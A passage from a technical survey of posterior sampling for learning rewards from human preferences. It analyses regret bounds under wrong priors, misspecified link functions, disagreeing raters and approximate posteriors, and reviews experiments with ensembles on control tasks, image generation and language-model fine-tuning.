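| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| 0 | 0.70 | 0 |

If each hypothesis is true half the time, the regret is 0.5 but the reward error is only 0.3. The proof starts by setting the two equal, so it would understate the regret by 0.2. Replacing the optimal value still works here, because the best option is worth 1 under both hypotheses. The 0.2 gap comes from the comparator, which is worth 0.7 on average under the learner's draws but only 0.5 in reality.

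The learner can still recover, because each comparison of A with B moves the posterior towards the truth. But the proof no longer bounds how much the learner loses before it recovers.

### A bound from the ratio of two priors

The simplest protection compares the two priors directly. Let $\rho$ be the prior that the learner uses and $\rho^*$ the distribution from which the true reward really comes. Suppose that $\rho^*(r) \le C\rho(r)$ for every reward function $r$. Write $R(r)$ for the learner's expected regret when the true reward is $r$. This number depends on $\rho$, because the learner uses $\rho$ to choose its policies, but it does not depend on $\rho^*$. Regret is never negative, so

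$$\sum_r \rho^*(r)R(r) = \sum_r \frac{\rho^*(r)}{\rho(r)}\,\rho(r)R(r) \;\le\; C\sum_r \rho(r)R(r).$$

The last sum is the Bayesian regret of a learner whose prior is right, and Wu and Sun's theorem bounds it. A wrong prior therefore multiplies the bound by at most $C$. Russo and Van Roy state this result for numerical rewards, but the argument doesn't depend on what the learner observes, so it holds for preferences too. In the example with equally likely hypotheses, $C$ is 0.5/0.3, or about 1.67. This bounds the first round's regret by 1.67 × 0.42 = 0.70, and the actual regret is 0.50.

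The same argument covers joint priors on the reward and the transition rule, which weakens the requirement that the two be independent. In the earlier door example, the reward is always in the room the door leads to. Only two of the four combinations of reward location and door destination can occur, each with probability 1/2. A learner that assumes independence gives each of the four probability 1/4. The true prior probability of any combination is at most twice the learner's, so the learner's expected regret is at most twice the bound for independent priors.

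For a single person with a fixed reward function, $\rho^*$ puts all its probability on that function. In a finite class, $C$ is then one over the prior probability of the true function, the factor derived in the first section. With a uniform prior on 1,000 reward functions, the bound becomes 1,000 times larger, and because it grows like $\sqrt{T}$, it takes a million times as many rounds to become informative. Wu and Sun's bound itself depends on the number of functions partly through its logarithm, which is about 7 for 1,000 functions.

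Large classes make the ratio useless even when the prior is only slightly too cautious. Suppose the learner assumes that the rewards of $d$ options are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, but they are in fact uniform between 0.5 and 1. Each option doubles the ratio, so $C = 2^d$, which is 4,096 for twelve options and about $10^{30}$ for a hundred. The learner probably loses little from such a prior, because answers soon correct it, but the ratio doesn't reflect this correction. The ratio can also be infinite for very similar priors, such as two normal distributions with the same width whose means differ by a tenth of a standard deviation.

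A bound based on total variation distance avoids this problem. The regret $R(r)$ lies between 0 and $2HT$, so replacing $\rho$ by $\rho^*$ changes the average regret by at most $2HT$ times the distance between the two distributions. With ten-step episodes, 10,000 rounds and a distance of 0.001, this adds at most 200 to a regret that could be as high as 200,000. For the two normal distributions, the distance is about 0.04, which would add up to 8,000. The added term grows linearly with $T$, so it eventually exceeds any bound of order $\sqrt{T}$.

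### Sharper results on wrong priors

*On the Prior Sensitivity of Thompson Sampling* (Liu and Li, 2015) determines how regret depends on the prior in a very small problem with numerical rewards, two actions and two possible models. If the true model has a small prior probability $p$, the regret of posterior sampling over $T$ rounds is at most of order $\sqrt{T/p}$, and on some problems it is at least that large. With $p = 1/1{,}000$ and a million rounds, $\sqrt{T/p}$ is about 32,000, whereas $\sqrt{T}/p$ is a million. If $p$ is close to 1, the regret is instead of order $\sqrt{(1-p)T}$, so a good prior does help. Liu and Li conjecture, but do not prove, that the same rates hold for more than two models.

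Their proof uses an elegant property of Bayes' rule. If the true model has posterior probability $p_t$, then the expected value of $1/p_{t+1}$ is exactly $1/p_t$. The property carries over to preferences, because it requires only that the learner compute the likelihood of each observation correctly. In the running example, comparing B with A moves the posterior probability of hypothesis 1 from 0.70 to either 0.86 or 0.46. If hypothesis 1 is true, the rise has probability 0.731, so the average of the inverse is

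$$0.731 \times \frac{1}{0.864} + 0.269 \times \frac{1}{0.462} = 1.43 = \frac{1}{0.70}.$$

A standard inequality for such processes then implies that, with probability at least 90%, the posterior probability of the true reward never falls below a tenth of its prior probability. This holds even if the learner's prior is badly wrong. A poor prior can still delay learning for a long time, but misleading answers will rarely push the true reward's probability far below its starting value. The rest of Liu and Li's proof is harder to transfer, because a learner with numerical rewards gets an observation every round, while a preference learner gets no useful information when it compares an option with itself.

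*Bayesian decision-making under misspecified priors with applications to meta-learning* (Simchowitz, Tosh and colleagues, 2021) compares a learner that uses the wrong prior with one that uses the right prior on the same problems, allowing arbitrary priors and any number of actions. If the priors are at total variation distance $\varepsilon$ and mean rewards span a range of at most $B$, the learners' total expected rewards over $T$ rounds differ by at most $2T^2\varepsilon B$. The bound is $n$ times larger for a learner that makes $n$ posterior draws per round.

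The proof has two stages:

1. On average over histories, the distance between the two learners' posteriors is at most $2\varepsilon$ in every round. Their choices in a round therefore differ with probability at most $2n\varepsilon$, and over $T$ rounds the chance that they differ at all is at most $2nT\varepsilon$.
2. Once the choices differ, the histories may have nothing more in common, so the proof allows the largest possible loss, $BT$.

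No general bound can be much better than this one, because Simchowitz and colleagues constructed problems with many more actions than rounds on which the loss is about $nT^2\varepsilon/2$. The bound is useful only over short periods. With rewards between 0 and 1 and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, it is 2 after ten rounds, but after fifty rounds it is 50, the largest possible total reward.

Simchowitz and colleagues proved this for bandits and extended it to general decision problems with hidden states. Preferences should fit that framework if the hidden state includes the true reward. For a learner that queries in every round and runs two policies per round, the two stages give a limit of $4nHT^2\varepsilon$, with $n = 1$ for PbTS and $n = 2$ for DPS. The query rule in PbTS is an obstacle because it compares an exact posterior average with a threshold, so a tiny change in the prior can switch a query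 on or off. Estimating this average from a fixed number of draws avoids the discontinuity, but those draws count towards $n$.

One way to get a reliable prior is to learn it from earlier tasks. A system that serves many people could treat each person's reward function as a draw from the population, which makes the Bayesian assumption literally true. Simchowitz and colleagues tested this on simulated bandit problems with numerical rewards, six actions and ten rounds per task. A learner that estimated both the means and the correlations of a normal prior from 5,000 exploratory tasks eventually did nearly as well as one that knew the prior. A learner that estimated only the means levelled off at much lower performance. The corresponding theorem is far more conservative, requiring tens of millions of tasks to come within a distance of 0.005 of the prior, even when its constants are ignored.

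### When the class omits the true reward

No ratio bound helps if the learner gives the true reward a prior probability of zero, since no answer can then raise it. Dai, Chen and Qian (2026), in *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification*, studied what posterior sampling does in this case. Their learner observes numerical rewards with normal noise and considers two models of two actions, neither of which need be right. If the models recommend different actions, there are three possibilities:

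- One model fits the data better whichever action the learner takes. The posterior converges to that model.
- Each model fits better when the learner follows its recommendation. The posterior converges to one of them, but chance determines which one.
- Each model fits worse when the learner follows its recommendation. The posterior never settles, and the learner keeps switching between the two actions.

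Dai and colleagues give the example of a firm with two theories of demand. A high price is best under one theory and a low price under the other. If sales at each price support the theory behind that price, the firm may keep the wrong price forever. If sales at each price count against that theory, the firm keeps switching prices even though demand is stable. Regret grows linearly with $T$ when the firm keeps switching, and also whenever the posterior settles on a model that leads to the wrong action.

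With preferences, a two-function class behaves differently. Suppose that each episode is a single choice, and that A is best under one reward function and B under the other. PbTS then plays only A and B, and only comparisons between them are informative. On average, these comparisons always favour the same function, so the posterior settles on it, but it can be the wrong one. Suppose the true reward of A is 0.2 higher than that of B, so that a person prefers A 55% of the time. The first candidate ranks A higher by 2.94, which implies a 95% preference for A. The second ranks B higher by 0.2, which implies a 45% preference for A. The second prediction is much closer to the truth, so each comparison between A and B roughly doubles that candidate's odds on average. The learner ends up choosing B for both policies in almost every round and loses 0.2 on each, even though the first candidate ranks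 the options correctly.

In larger classes, the pairs that PbTS compares depend on its posterior, so the posterior might fail to settle there too. Dai and colleagues find that permanent mixing over all the models becomes harder to sustain as the number of models grows, although their results do not cover preferences.

### When the link function is wrong

With a different link function, the same answers imply different rewards. This may not matter when comparing two fixed responses, because any symmetric increasing link ranks the one that wins more often higher, but it does matter when the learner must weigh a likely small gain against an unlikely large one.

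Suppose an episode can have a bad, a fair or an excellent outcome, with rewards 0, 1 and 5. A safe policy always leads to the fair outcome, so its value is 1. A risky policy leads to the excellent outcome 22% of the time and otherwise to the bad one, so its value is 1.1. The person answers at random 10% of the time, as in Christiano and colleagues' model, but the learner assumes the plain logistic link. Random answers make large reward differences look smaller. With many answers spread evenly over the three pairs of outcomes, the best fit gives the fair outcome a reward of about 0.80 and the excellent one about 3.20, relative to the bad outcome. The risky policy then appears to be worth 0.70 and the safe one 0.80, so the learner prefers the safe one, and more answers of the same kind make it more confident.

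Such errors can matter in practice. *Sign-SZPO* (2025) tested several methods in two simulated environments where the true link was linear but the methods assumed a logistic one. Most of them performed much worse than with the right link. The paper's own method performed about as well as with the right link, because it estimates only which of two policies is better, not by how much. The experiments did not include posterior sampling.

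A learner can also estimate the link function. In *Semiparametric Preference Optimization*, Kallus (2025) considers language models that maximise reward while staying within a fixed distance of a reference policy. One of his methods searches jointly for the policy and the increasing link function that make the recorded preferences most probable. Under conditions on the data and the class of policies, the policy it finds converges to the best policy whatever the true link function is, and this guarantee uses no prior or posterior.

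With at least three responses, the same answers can help identify both the link and the rewards, because the differences in reward have to add up. In the example, the logistic link converts the person's answers into differences of 0.89 between fair and bad and 2.65 between excellent and fair. These add up to 3.53, but a direct comparison of excellent with bad gives only 2.82, so the link is wrong. Kallus uses this additivity to show that sufficiently varied comparisons determine the rewards apart from their level and scale.

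A Bayesian learner could do something similar by putting a prior on the link function and drawing it together with the reward. Wu and Sun's decomposition would still hold, since it does not involve the link, but their bound on the disagreement between draws would not. Doubling all rewards and stretching the link to match leaves every preference probability unchanged, so two draws could disagree about the size of a reward difference no matter how many preferences the learner observes. The prior would have to fix the scale, for example by setting the rewards of two reference trajectories.

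Another option is to learn only the ranking. An appendix to *Latent Order Bandits* (2026) outlines posterior sampling over a list of possible rankings. The method assumes some minimum probability that a person's answer agrees with the true ranking, and lowers each ranking's weight according to how many answers contradict it. The learner does not need to know how preference probabilities depend on rewards, but a ranking is not enough to decide whether a 22% chance of an excellent outcome is worth the risk.

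### When people disagree

Even if everyone's answers follow the assumed link function, a learner that pools answers from people with different rewards can go wrong. Suppose that 75% of people think A is better than B by 1, and 25% think B is better by 4. A randomly chosen person then prefers A with probability

$$0.75 \times 0.731 + 0.25 \times 0.018 = 0.553.$$

Under the logistic link, the pooled answers match those of a single person for whom A is better by 0.21. With enough answers, the posterior concentrates on that difference, which neither group holds. If the goal is to maximise the average reward, the posterior also favours the wrong option, because B is better by 0.25 on average. The minority's preference is four times as strong as the majority's, but each answer only picks one option, so strong preferences have limited influence.

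When the answers come from people with different rewards, the regret in Wu and Sun's theorem has no clear meaning until one decides whose loss to measure. If the learner knows who gave each answer, it can keep a separate posterior for each person, and the theorem applies to each of them. Choosing one policy for everyone then requires a rule for combining their rewards, which the learner cannot get from the answers alone.

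With three or more responses, pooled answers usually fit no single Bradley–Terry reward. The posterior then gives more weight to reward functions that better predict the answers to the pairs the learner has compared, so a different choice of pairs can lead to a different reward, even with unlimited data. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) constructs an example in which the best fit is misleading, using four responses in two groups and preferences that no Bradley–Terry reward can produce. A weighted average of the log-odds between the groups favours the first group, but the best-fitting reward gives that group the lower mean. The example shows that such a reversal is possible, but not how common it is.

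### Inexact posteriors

Even with a correct prior, class and link, computing the posterior exactly is rarely possible for large models. Phan, Abbasi-Yadkori and Domke (2019), in *Thompson Sampling with Approximate Inference*, asked whether a small error is harmless. They considered bandits with numerical rewards and measured the error by the α-divergence between the posterior $p$ and the approximation $q$,

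$$D_\alpha = \frac{1-\int p(x)^{\alpha}q(x)^{1-\alpha}\,dx}{\alpha(1-\alpha)}.$$

With a large $\alpha$, the divergence heavily penalises a $q$ that misses possibilities $p$ allows, while with a small $\alpha$ it heavily penalises a $q$ that includes possibilities $p$ has nearly ruled out.

Phan and colleagues proved that keeping one such divergence below a constant does not guarantee sublinear Bayesian or worst-case regret, however small the constant. For $\alpha > 0$, the approximation can give a bad action the same small probability in every round, long after the exact posterior has ruled it out. If this probability is 0.1% and the action loses 1 each time, the loss over a million rounds is about 1,000, and it grows in proportion to $T$. For $\alpha < 1$, the approximation can leave out the best action, so the learner never collects the data that would correct the error.

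Phan and colleagues simulated a choice between two actions with mean rewards of 0.6 and 0.5, using a prior that favoured the worse action. They multiplied the posterior's standard deviation by 4.5 in one version and by 0.3 in another. Over 100 rounds, both versions had higher regret than exact sampling. The wide version explored too much, and the narrow one mostly stayed with the worse action.

In their proof for $\alpha < 1$, the rewards of the worse action must carry no information about which action is better. Preference feedback meets this condition when a learner compares an option with itself. If the approximation in the running example always draws hypothesis 1, the learner compares A with A forever, like the earlier learner that acts on the maximum-likelihood estimate, and each policy loses 0.3 per round on average. The error, measured by the KL divergence of the approximation from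 the posterior, is $\ln(1/0.7)$, or about 0.36. If the posterior instead starts with probability 0.99 on hypothesis 1, the error is only about 0.01, but each policy still loses 0.01 per round on average. An arbitrarily small constant error can therefore cause linear Bayesian regret with preferences too.

For $\alpha \le 0$, Phan and colleagues restored sublinear regret by making the learner occasionally choose an action at random. A probability of $1/t$ in round $t$ is enough, or about 14 random choices in a million rounds. This should also work for preferences when there are few options, since a random choice leads to a comparison between different options. It would not work for a language model, because a random response is almost never a good one.

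The regret bound for PbTS still grows like $\sqrt{T}$ if the error in the approximate posterior shrinks like $1/\sqrt{t}$. This result comes from a new calculation for a learner that queries in every round. Let $\eta_t$ be the total variation distance between the approximate and exact posteriors in round $t$. We can pair each approximate draw with an exact one so that they differ with probability at most $\eta_t$. The original proof applies when the two draws are equal, and a round in which they differ adds at most a fixed multiple of $H$ to the bound. The total increase is therefore of order $H\sum_t \eta_t$. The sum is about $2\sqrt{T}$ if $\eta_t$ shrinks like $1/\sqrt{t}$, but an error that stays at 1% adds a term proportional to $T$.

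For linear bandits with numerical rewards, the error in the approximate posterior does not have to vanish. Huang, Lam and Zhang (2024) proved in *Bayesian Bandit Algorithms with Approximate Inference in Stochastic Linear Bandits* that posterior sampling keeps its worst-case regret rate of $d^{3/2}\sqrt{T}$, with larger constants, if two different α-divergences between the approximate and exact posteriors both stay bounded. They also confirmed that bounding only one is not enough.

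To see why a pair can succeed, suppose that the divergences for $\alpha = 2$ and $\alpha = -1$ are both at most 0.5, and that some option is best with posterior probability $p$. The first limit means that the learner chooses that option with probability at least $p^2/2$, so it cannot ignore the option. The second means that the probability is at most $\sqrt{2p}$, so the learner eventually stops choosing an option ruled out by the evidence. With $p = 0.3$, the learner chooses the option at least 4.5% of the time, and with $p = 1/10{,}000$ at most 1.4%. Both limits also apply to draws from a posterior based on preferences, but Huang and colleagues' regret bound does not cover that case. Practical methods such as ensembles rarely guarantee a limit on either divergence.

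## What experiments with approximate posteriors show

Computing the exact posterior is infeasible for large neural networks, so experimenters sample from an approximation. The proof for PbTS applies to a learner that does this only if each sampled reward has the same distribution as the true reward given the history, and is independent of the comparator.

### What counts as a draw

| Approximation | One draw | Two draws, given only the data |
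|---|---|---|
| Laplace approximation | A sample from a normal distribution around the most probable parameters | Independent |
| Bootstrapping | The best fit to a randomly altered copy of the data | Independent if the learner alters the data afresh each time |
| Ensemble | One of several trained reward models, picked at random | Dependent, because both picks come from the same few models |
| Epistemic neural network | The reward function for one random value of an extra input | Dependent, because both use the same trained weights |

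A Laplace approximation is wider when the posterior falls off more slowly around its peak. Suppose the prior on one reward difference is normal with mean 0 and variance 1, the link function is logistic, and a person prefers $\tau^1$ to $\tau^0$ in eight of ten comparisons. The most probable difference is 0.90, and the approximation has a standard deviation of 0.57. Draws from the approximation rank $\tau^1$ below $\tau^0$ in 5.8% of cases, compared with 4.9% for draws from the exact posterior. The method is less reliable for neural networks, because their posteriors can have many separate peaks and the approximation describes only one.

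Agnihotri and colleagues use bootstrapping in the practical version of PSPL. For each draw, the learner keeps each answer from the online rounds with probability 0.75 and each recorded answer with probability 0.6. It also shifts the prior by a random amount, then finds the parameters that fit best. It repeats this process for the round's second policy, so the two draws are independent given the data. *Online Bandit Learning with Offline Preference Data for Improved RLHF* (2024) uses a similar method for a learner that combines recorded preferences with numerical rewards, but adds normal noise to the rewards instead of dropping some of them.

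The probability of keeping an answer determines how much the draws vary. For an average of many observations, the draws have 58% of the posterior's standard deviation when the probability is 0.75, 82% when it is 0.6, and 100% when it is 0.5. Agnihotri and colleagues chose the probabilities that performed best, which may not be the ones that best approximate the posterior.

An ensemble can meet at most one of the proof's two conditions, which are that separate picks are independent given the history and that each pick has the same distribution as the true reward. The models in an ensemble start from different random weights and learn from the same answers. If the history includes the starting weights, separate picks are independent, but each pick is one of, say, ten known functions. The true reward is almost certainly none of them, so its distribution differs from the pick's. If the history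 leaves out the starting weights, the distributions might match, but the picks are dependent.

The dependence itself may do little harm. In the earlier example with options A and B, suppose each of ten models is an exact posterior draw and the learner picks two per round. The two picks are the same model 10% of the time, so the reward error is 0.378 while the regret is 0.42. With 100 models, the reward error is 0.416.

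A small ensemble is more likely to cause trouble by leaving out options that might be the best. If an option has a 5% posterior probability of being the best, there is a 60% chance that none of ten models ranks it first, compared with 0.6% for 100 models. Exact posterior sampling would try that option after about twenty rounds on average, but an ensemble reuses the same models each round, so it may not try the option until new answers change their rankings.

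Performance depends on more than the number of draws, however. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) compares an ensemble of five reward models with methods that learn a distribution over parameters and draw 100 samples from it. Even when every method used five samples, the paper's own method, PreferenceEKF, had the highest likelihood on held-out preferences.

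An epistemic neural network has an extra random input called the epistemic index. Each value of the index gives one complete reward function. An ensemble is the simplest case, in which the index identifies one of the ensemble's models.

In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) use 100 reward functions, one for each value of an index. Each function adds the outputs of two small networks to a shared estimate of the reward. One network has fixed random weights, and the other learns from the answers. The fixed networks help keep the reward functions apart where there is little data.

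### Simulated control problems

Novoseller and colleagues tested Dueling Posterior Sampling (DPS) on three simulated problems, with 100 runs of each algorithm. The first was RiverSwim, where a small reward is easy to find and a larger one lies upstream. The second used random decision processes with ten states and five actions. In the third, Mountain Car, an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to build enough speed to climb a hill. Mountain Car episodes start in random states and last up to 500 steps.

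A simulated rater compared the total rewards of two trajectories. In most tests, the probability of preferring one trajectory was the logistic function of the reward difference divided by a noise level $c$. Setting $c = 1$ gives the usual logistic link. With $c = 10$, the rater prefers a trajectory with 1 more unit of reward 52% of the time, and with $c = 0.001$ it practically always does. Novoseller and colleagues also tried a linear rule that made the answers even noisier.

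The experiments measured the reward that each learner collected while learning, which corresponds to regret. Dueling Posterior Sampling (DPS) clearly outperformed Every-Visit Preference Monte Carlo (EPMC), an earlier algorithm for preference feedback. It was also competitive with a posterior sampling learner that had far more information because it received the numerical reward of every step.

EPMC is a weak baseline for this purpose. It explores by taking random actions with some probability, which lowers its reward. It also assumes that the two trajectories in a comparison start in the same state, which is generally not true in Mountain Car with random starts. The comparison with the learner that received numerical rewards is more informative, because it shows how little DPS lost by learning only from preferences.

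In RiverSwim, most versions of DPS did better with noisier answers ($c = 1$) than with almost noiseless ones. Novoseller and colleagues explain that the policy that collects the small reward is harder to escape when preferences are least noisy. This is probably because the answers then consistently favor that policy over failed attempts to swim upstream, and an occasional contrary answer keeps the learner trying.

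The tests also went beyond what the theorem for DPS covers. The simulated answers mostly followed a logistic link rather than a linear one, Mountain Car episodes varied in length, and the best results often came from Gaussian processes, for which Novoseller and colleagues have no complete regret proof. DPS thus seems to work despite some departures from the theorem's assumptions, at least in problems with a few hundred states and actions.

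Agnihotri and colleagues ran the bootstrapped version of PSPL on RiverSwim and Mountain Car, also with a simulated rater. They measured simple regret, which concerns only the final policy, and cumulative regret. In the main comparison, PSPL started with 1,000 recorded preferences from a well-informed ($\lambda = 50$) and consistent ($\beta = 10$) rater. Over five runs, it had lower regret than DPS and the optimistic algorithm LPbRL.

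Part of this advantage may come from the recorded data, which LPbRL cannot use. DPS used the data to initialise its models, but PSPL was also given the rater's values of $\lambda$ and $\beta$. In further tests, PSPL's regret fell substantially when the rater was better informed or more consistent. More recorded preferences also reduced regret, even with a less consistent rater ($\beta = 5$).

### Human preferences between images

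Agnihotri and colleagues also tested PSPL on image generation, using real human preferences from Pick-a-Pic, a dataset of more than 500,000 pairwise comparisons of images generated from about 35,000 prompts. A diffusion model produces an image by removing noise step by step, and the trajectory is the whole sequence of steps.

In the examples shown, PSPL's final images had higher rewards than DPS's, averaged over five runs. The researchers infer from this that PSPL had lower simple regret. But the rewards are estimates, and an image can score well because its estimate is wrong. To measure regret for the people whose preferences matter, the researchers would need new human comparisons between the two algorithms' images. They left LPbRL out of this test because it has to search confidence sets that become too large.

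### Larger tests on language models

In the largest recent test, Asghari and colleagues trained a nine-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma, using up to 200,000 prompts on subjects such as writing, coding and mathematics. The rater was simulated by a reward model built on the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback. It scored both responses to a prompt and chose one at random, with probabilities given by the Bradley–Terry model.

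For each prompt, the learner generated 16 responses and selected the pair whose predicted preference probability varied most across the 100 reward functions. One prompt asked whether a comment about drinking water was positive or negative. The probability varied least for "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and asking about that pair would have taught the learner almost nothing. It varied most for "positive" and "Neutral.".

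Asghari and colleagues measured final quality rather than regret, calculating how often the rater would prefer the trained model's response to the original model's on 1,000 new prompts. Their algorithm used fewer than 20,000 comparisons to match a standard method trained on 200,000. The standard method collects all its comparisons on responses from the original model, fits one reward model and then optimises the language model against it.

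Uncertainty estimates account for only part of this tenfold saving. The new algorithm also updates the language model after every batch of 64 choices, so later comparisons involve better responses. It also adds a small positive constant to each training signal, which prevented the collapse in performance that Asghari and colleagues saw in earlier online methods. An online version with the same constant but no uncertainty estimates also did much better than the standard method. The difference between the two online versions is the fairest measure of what the uncertainty estimates add, and it is smaller than the tenfold figure suggests.

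Asghari and colleagues also project that their method would need a million choices to match the standard method with a billion. This projection is speculative because it extends the standard method's curve to 5,000 times the largest amount of data they used.

Their algorithm optimises the language model against the single shared estimate and uses the 100 reward functions only to choose questions. This is not posterior sampling, which draws a reward function and follows the best policy for it. The way the algorithm chooses questions is closer to the query rule in PbTS. The variance of a predicted probability is half the average squared difference between two independent draws, so both rules select pairs on which draws disagree.

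### Earlier tests with posterior draws

*Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues, 2024) tested a method much closer to posterior sampling. For each prompt, a small language model, Gemini Nano, generated 100 candidate responses. The learner then picked one of ten reward models at random and chose the candidate that model scored highest. To choose the second response, it picked a reward model at random again, repeating until the two responses differed. If they were still the same after 30 attempts, it chose the second response at random.

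The simulated rater was a reward model built on the larger Gemini Pro and fitted to human preference data. Its choices matched human choices in held-out data about 75% of the time. They were noisy enough that repeating a comparison gave the same result only 62% of the time on average, which is roughly what one would expect if one response in a typical pair won 75% of the time.

Dwaracherla and colleagues compared three other ways of choosing the pair:

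- Passive exploration takes two responses directly from the language model.
- Boltzmann exploration favours responses with high scores under a single reward model.
- Infomax picks the pair whose preference probability varies most across the ensemble.

Dwaracherla and colleagues measured how often the rater preferred the learner's best response to one from Gemini Nano on 2,048 new prompts, averaged over five runs. Posterior sampling did best. It needed about a tenth as many queries to match the quality that passive exploration reached with 30,000. Infomax learned quickly at first but later fell far behind. They suggest that it kept selecting queries about responses already known to be poor, because it selects queries for the information they provide, whether or not that information helps to find the best response.

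A selection rule nearly identical to infomax worked well for Asghari and colleagues two years later. It may have worked because their candidates came from a language model that kept improving, which left fewer poor responses to waste questions on. They did not test posterior sampling in that setup, so it is unclear which rule would have done better.

In *Sample-Efficient Alignment for LLMs*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) updated the language model as well as the reward models. Their algorithm, SEA, also uses an ensemble and treats a randomly picked member as a posterior draw. They tested it on a summarisation task with three Pythia models of 1 to 6.9 billion parameters. In the main experiments, the rater was a reward model that always preferred the response with the higher score.

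SEA needed between a half and a fifth as many queries as an online method that did not choose its comparisons actively. It also beat two other active methods, XPO and APL. Part of SEA's advantage comes from training the language model on additional preferences generated by the ensemble. When Liu and colleagues removed this step, SEA still outperformed the online method. Results were more variable when they used GPT-4o-mini as the rater.

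Unlike the other two language-model studies, this one compared the quality of responses during learning with the quality of the final model. Liu and colleagues tested three ways of choosing the pair:

| First response | Second response | Quality during learning | Speed of improvement in the final model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best for one draw | Best for another draw | Highest | Slowest |
| Best for one draw | The one whose comparison with the first is most uncertain | Intermediate | Fastest |
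| Part of the most uncertain pair | Part of the most uncertain pair | Lowest | Intermediate |

Quality during learning is the closest of these measures to regret, because regret counts both responses in every round. Choosing both responses by posterior draws, a method designed to keep regret low, did best on this measure. When annotators are paid and only the final model matters, it was better to choose one response by a posterior draw and the other to make the comparison uncertain. This ranking covers only these three strategies on a summarisation task, but it shows why the final model's win rate is poor evidence about a regret bound.

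Using an independent draw for each response also differs from using one draw for both. In *Shattering the Agent-Environment Interface for Fine-Tuning Inclusive Language Models* (2023), the learner samples one language model from an ensemble and uses it to generate both responses to a prompt. The two responses can therefore differ only because generation is random.

### How far the learners are from the theorems

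The language-model experiments give good evidence that uncertainty estimates can reduce the number of queries needed, but they don't show that the learners sample from anything close to the true posterior. Dwaracherla and colleagues set a parameter that controls how much the ensemble's members differ to whichever value performed best. They also trained on at most the latest 3,200 answers, whereas an exact posterior uses every answer. After 40,000 queries, 92% of the answers were no longer in the training data, although the networks may have retained some of what they learned from them.

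The experiments tested whether the ensemble's uncertainty was meaningful. Suppose a person prefers A to B either 90% or 10% of the time, and the learner assigns equal probability to both cases. It should give each answer a probability of 50%, but it should give two answers an 82% probability of agreeing. Under a single reward model that predicts 50%, the probability of agreement is only 50%. Detecting this difference requires scoring predictions of several answers jointly rather than one at a time.

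On such a joint test, the ensemble did much better than a single reward model, although the two scored similarly on individual answers. This is good evidence that the ensemble captures some real uncertainty, but a single reward model is a weak baseline because it doesn't represent uncertainty about which reward function is correct. The result also suggests caution about the likelihood comparison in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, since a method can achieve a high likelihood on individual answers even if its uncertainty is wrong.

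The language-model learners also approximate the search for the best response under each drawn reward function. PbTS assumes that the learner can find the optimal policy for each draw, but these learners search only a small set of candidates. If the model produces an excellent kind of response once in 1,000 attempts, a set of 100 candidates includes one 9.5% of the time, and a set of 16 only 1.6% of the time. When the set doesn't include one, the learner can't choose it, even with a perfect posterior.

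Requiring the two responses to differ also changes the regret. It avoids uninformative comparisons of a response with itself, but it prevents the learner from choosing the best response for both. In the example with options A and B, it raises the second response's expected regret from 0.42 to 0.58. Even a learner that knew A was better would have to show B, incurring a regret of 1 per round. Total regret then grows linearly with the number of rounds, unless several responses are tied for best. The requirement is sensible when only the final model matters, but it rules out a $\sqrt{T}$ bound on the regret of both responses.

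In the experiments by Dwaracherla and colleagues and by Asghari and colleagues, the simulated raters' choices followed the Bradley–Terry model exactly, so the learner had the right link function. Real people's choices may not follow that model, so the results may not carry over to them. The raters also used much larger networks than the learners, so the learners' reward models probably could not represent the true reward exactly. The savings in queries therefore do not seem to depend on having a reward class that contains the true reward.

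In *Thompson Sampling via Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, Menet, Terzić and colleagues (2025) fine-tune a language model to generate each response with roughly the posterior probability that it is the best one. Drawing a sample then only requires generating a response, with no search over candidates. Their regret bound explicitly includes the approximation errors, summed over all rounds, like the earlier calculation for PbTS. The learner observes numerical rewards, so the bound does not cover preference feedback.

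An experiment could directly test whether a preference learner's draws follow the posterior. The simulated rater would answer a fixed set of queries using a reward function drawn at random from the same distribution as the ensemble's untrained members, rather than a large reward model. An ensemble of ten models would then be trained on the answers. If the trained models were independent posterior draws, the rater's reward difference on a new pair would fall outside the range of their predictions in 2 out of 11 repetitions of the experiment on average, or about 18%. A much higher rate would mean that the ensemble is too confident.
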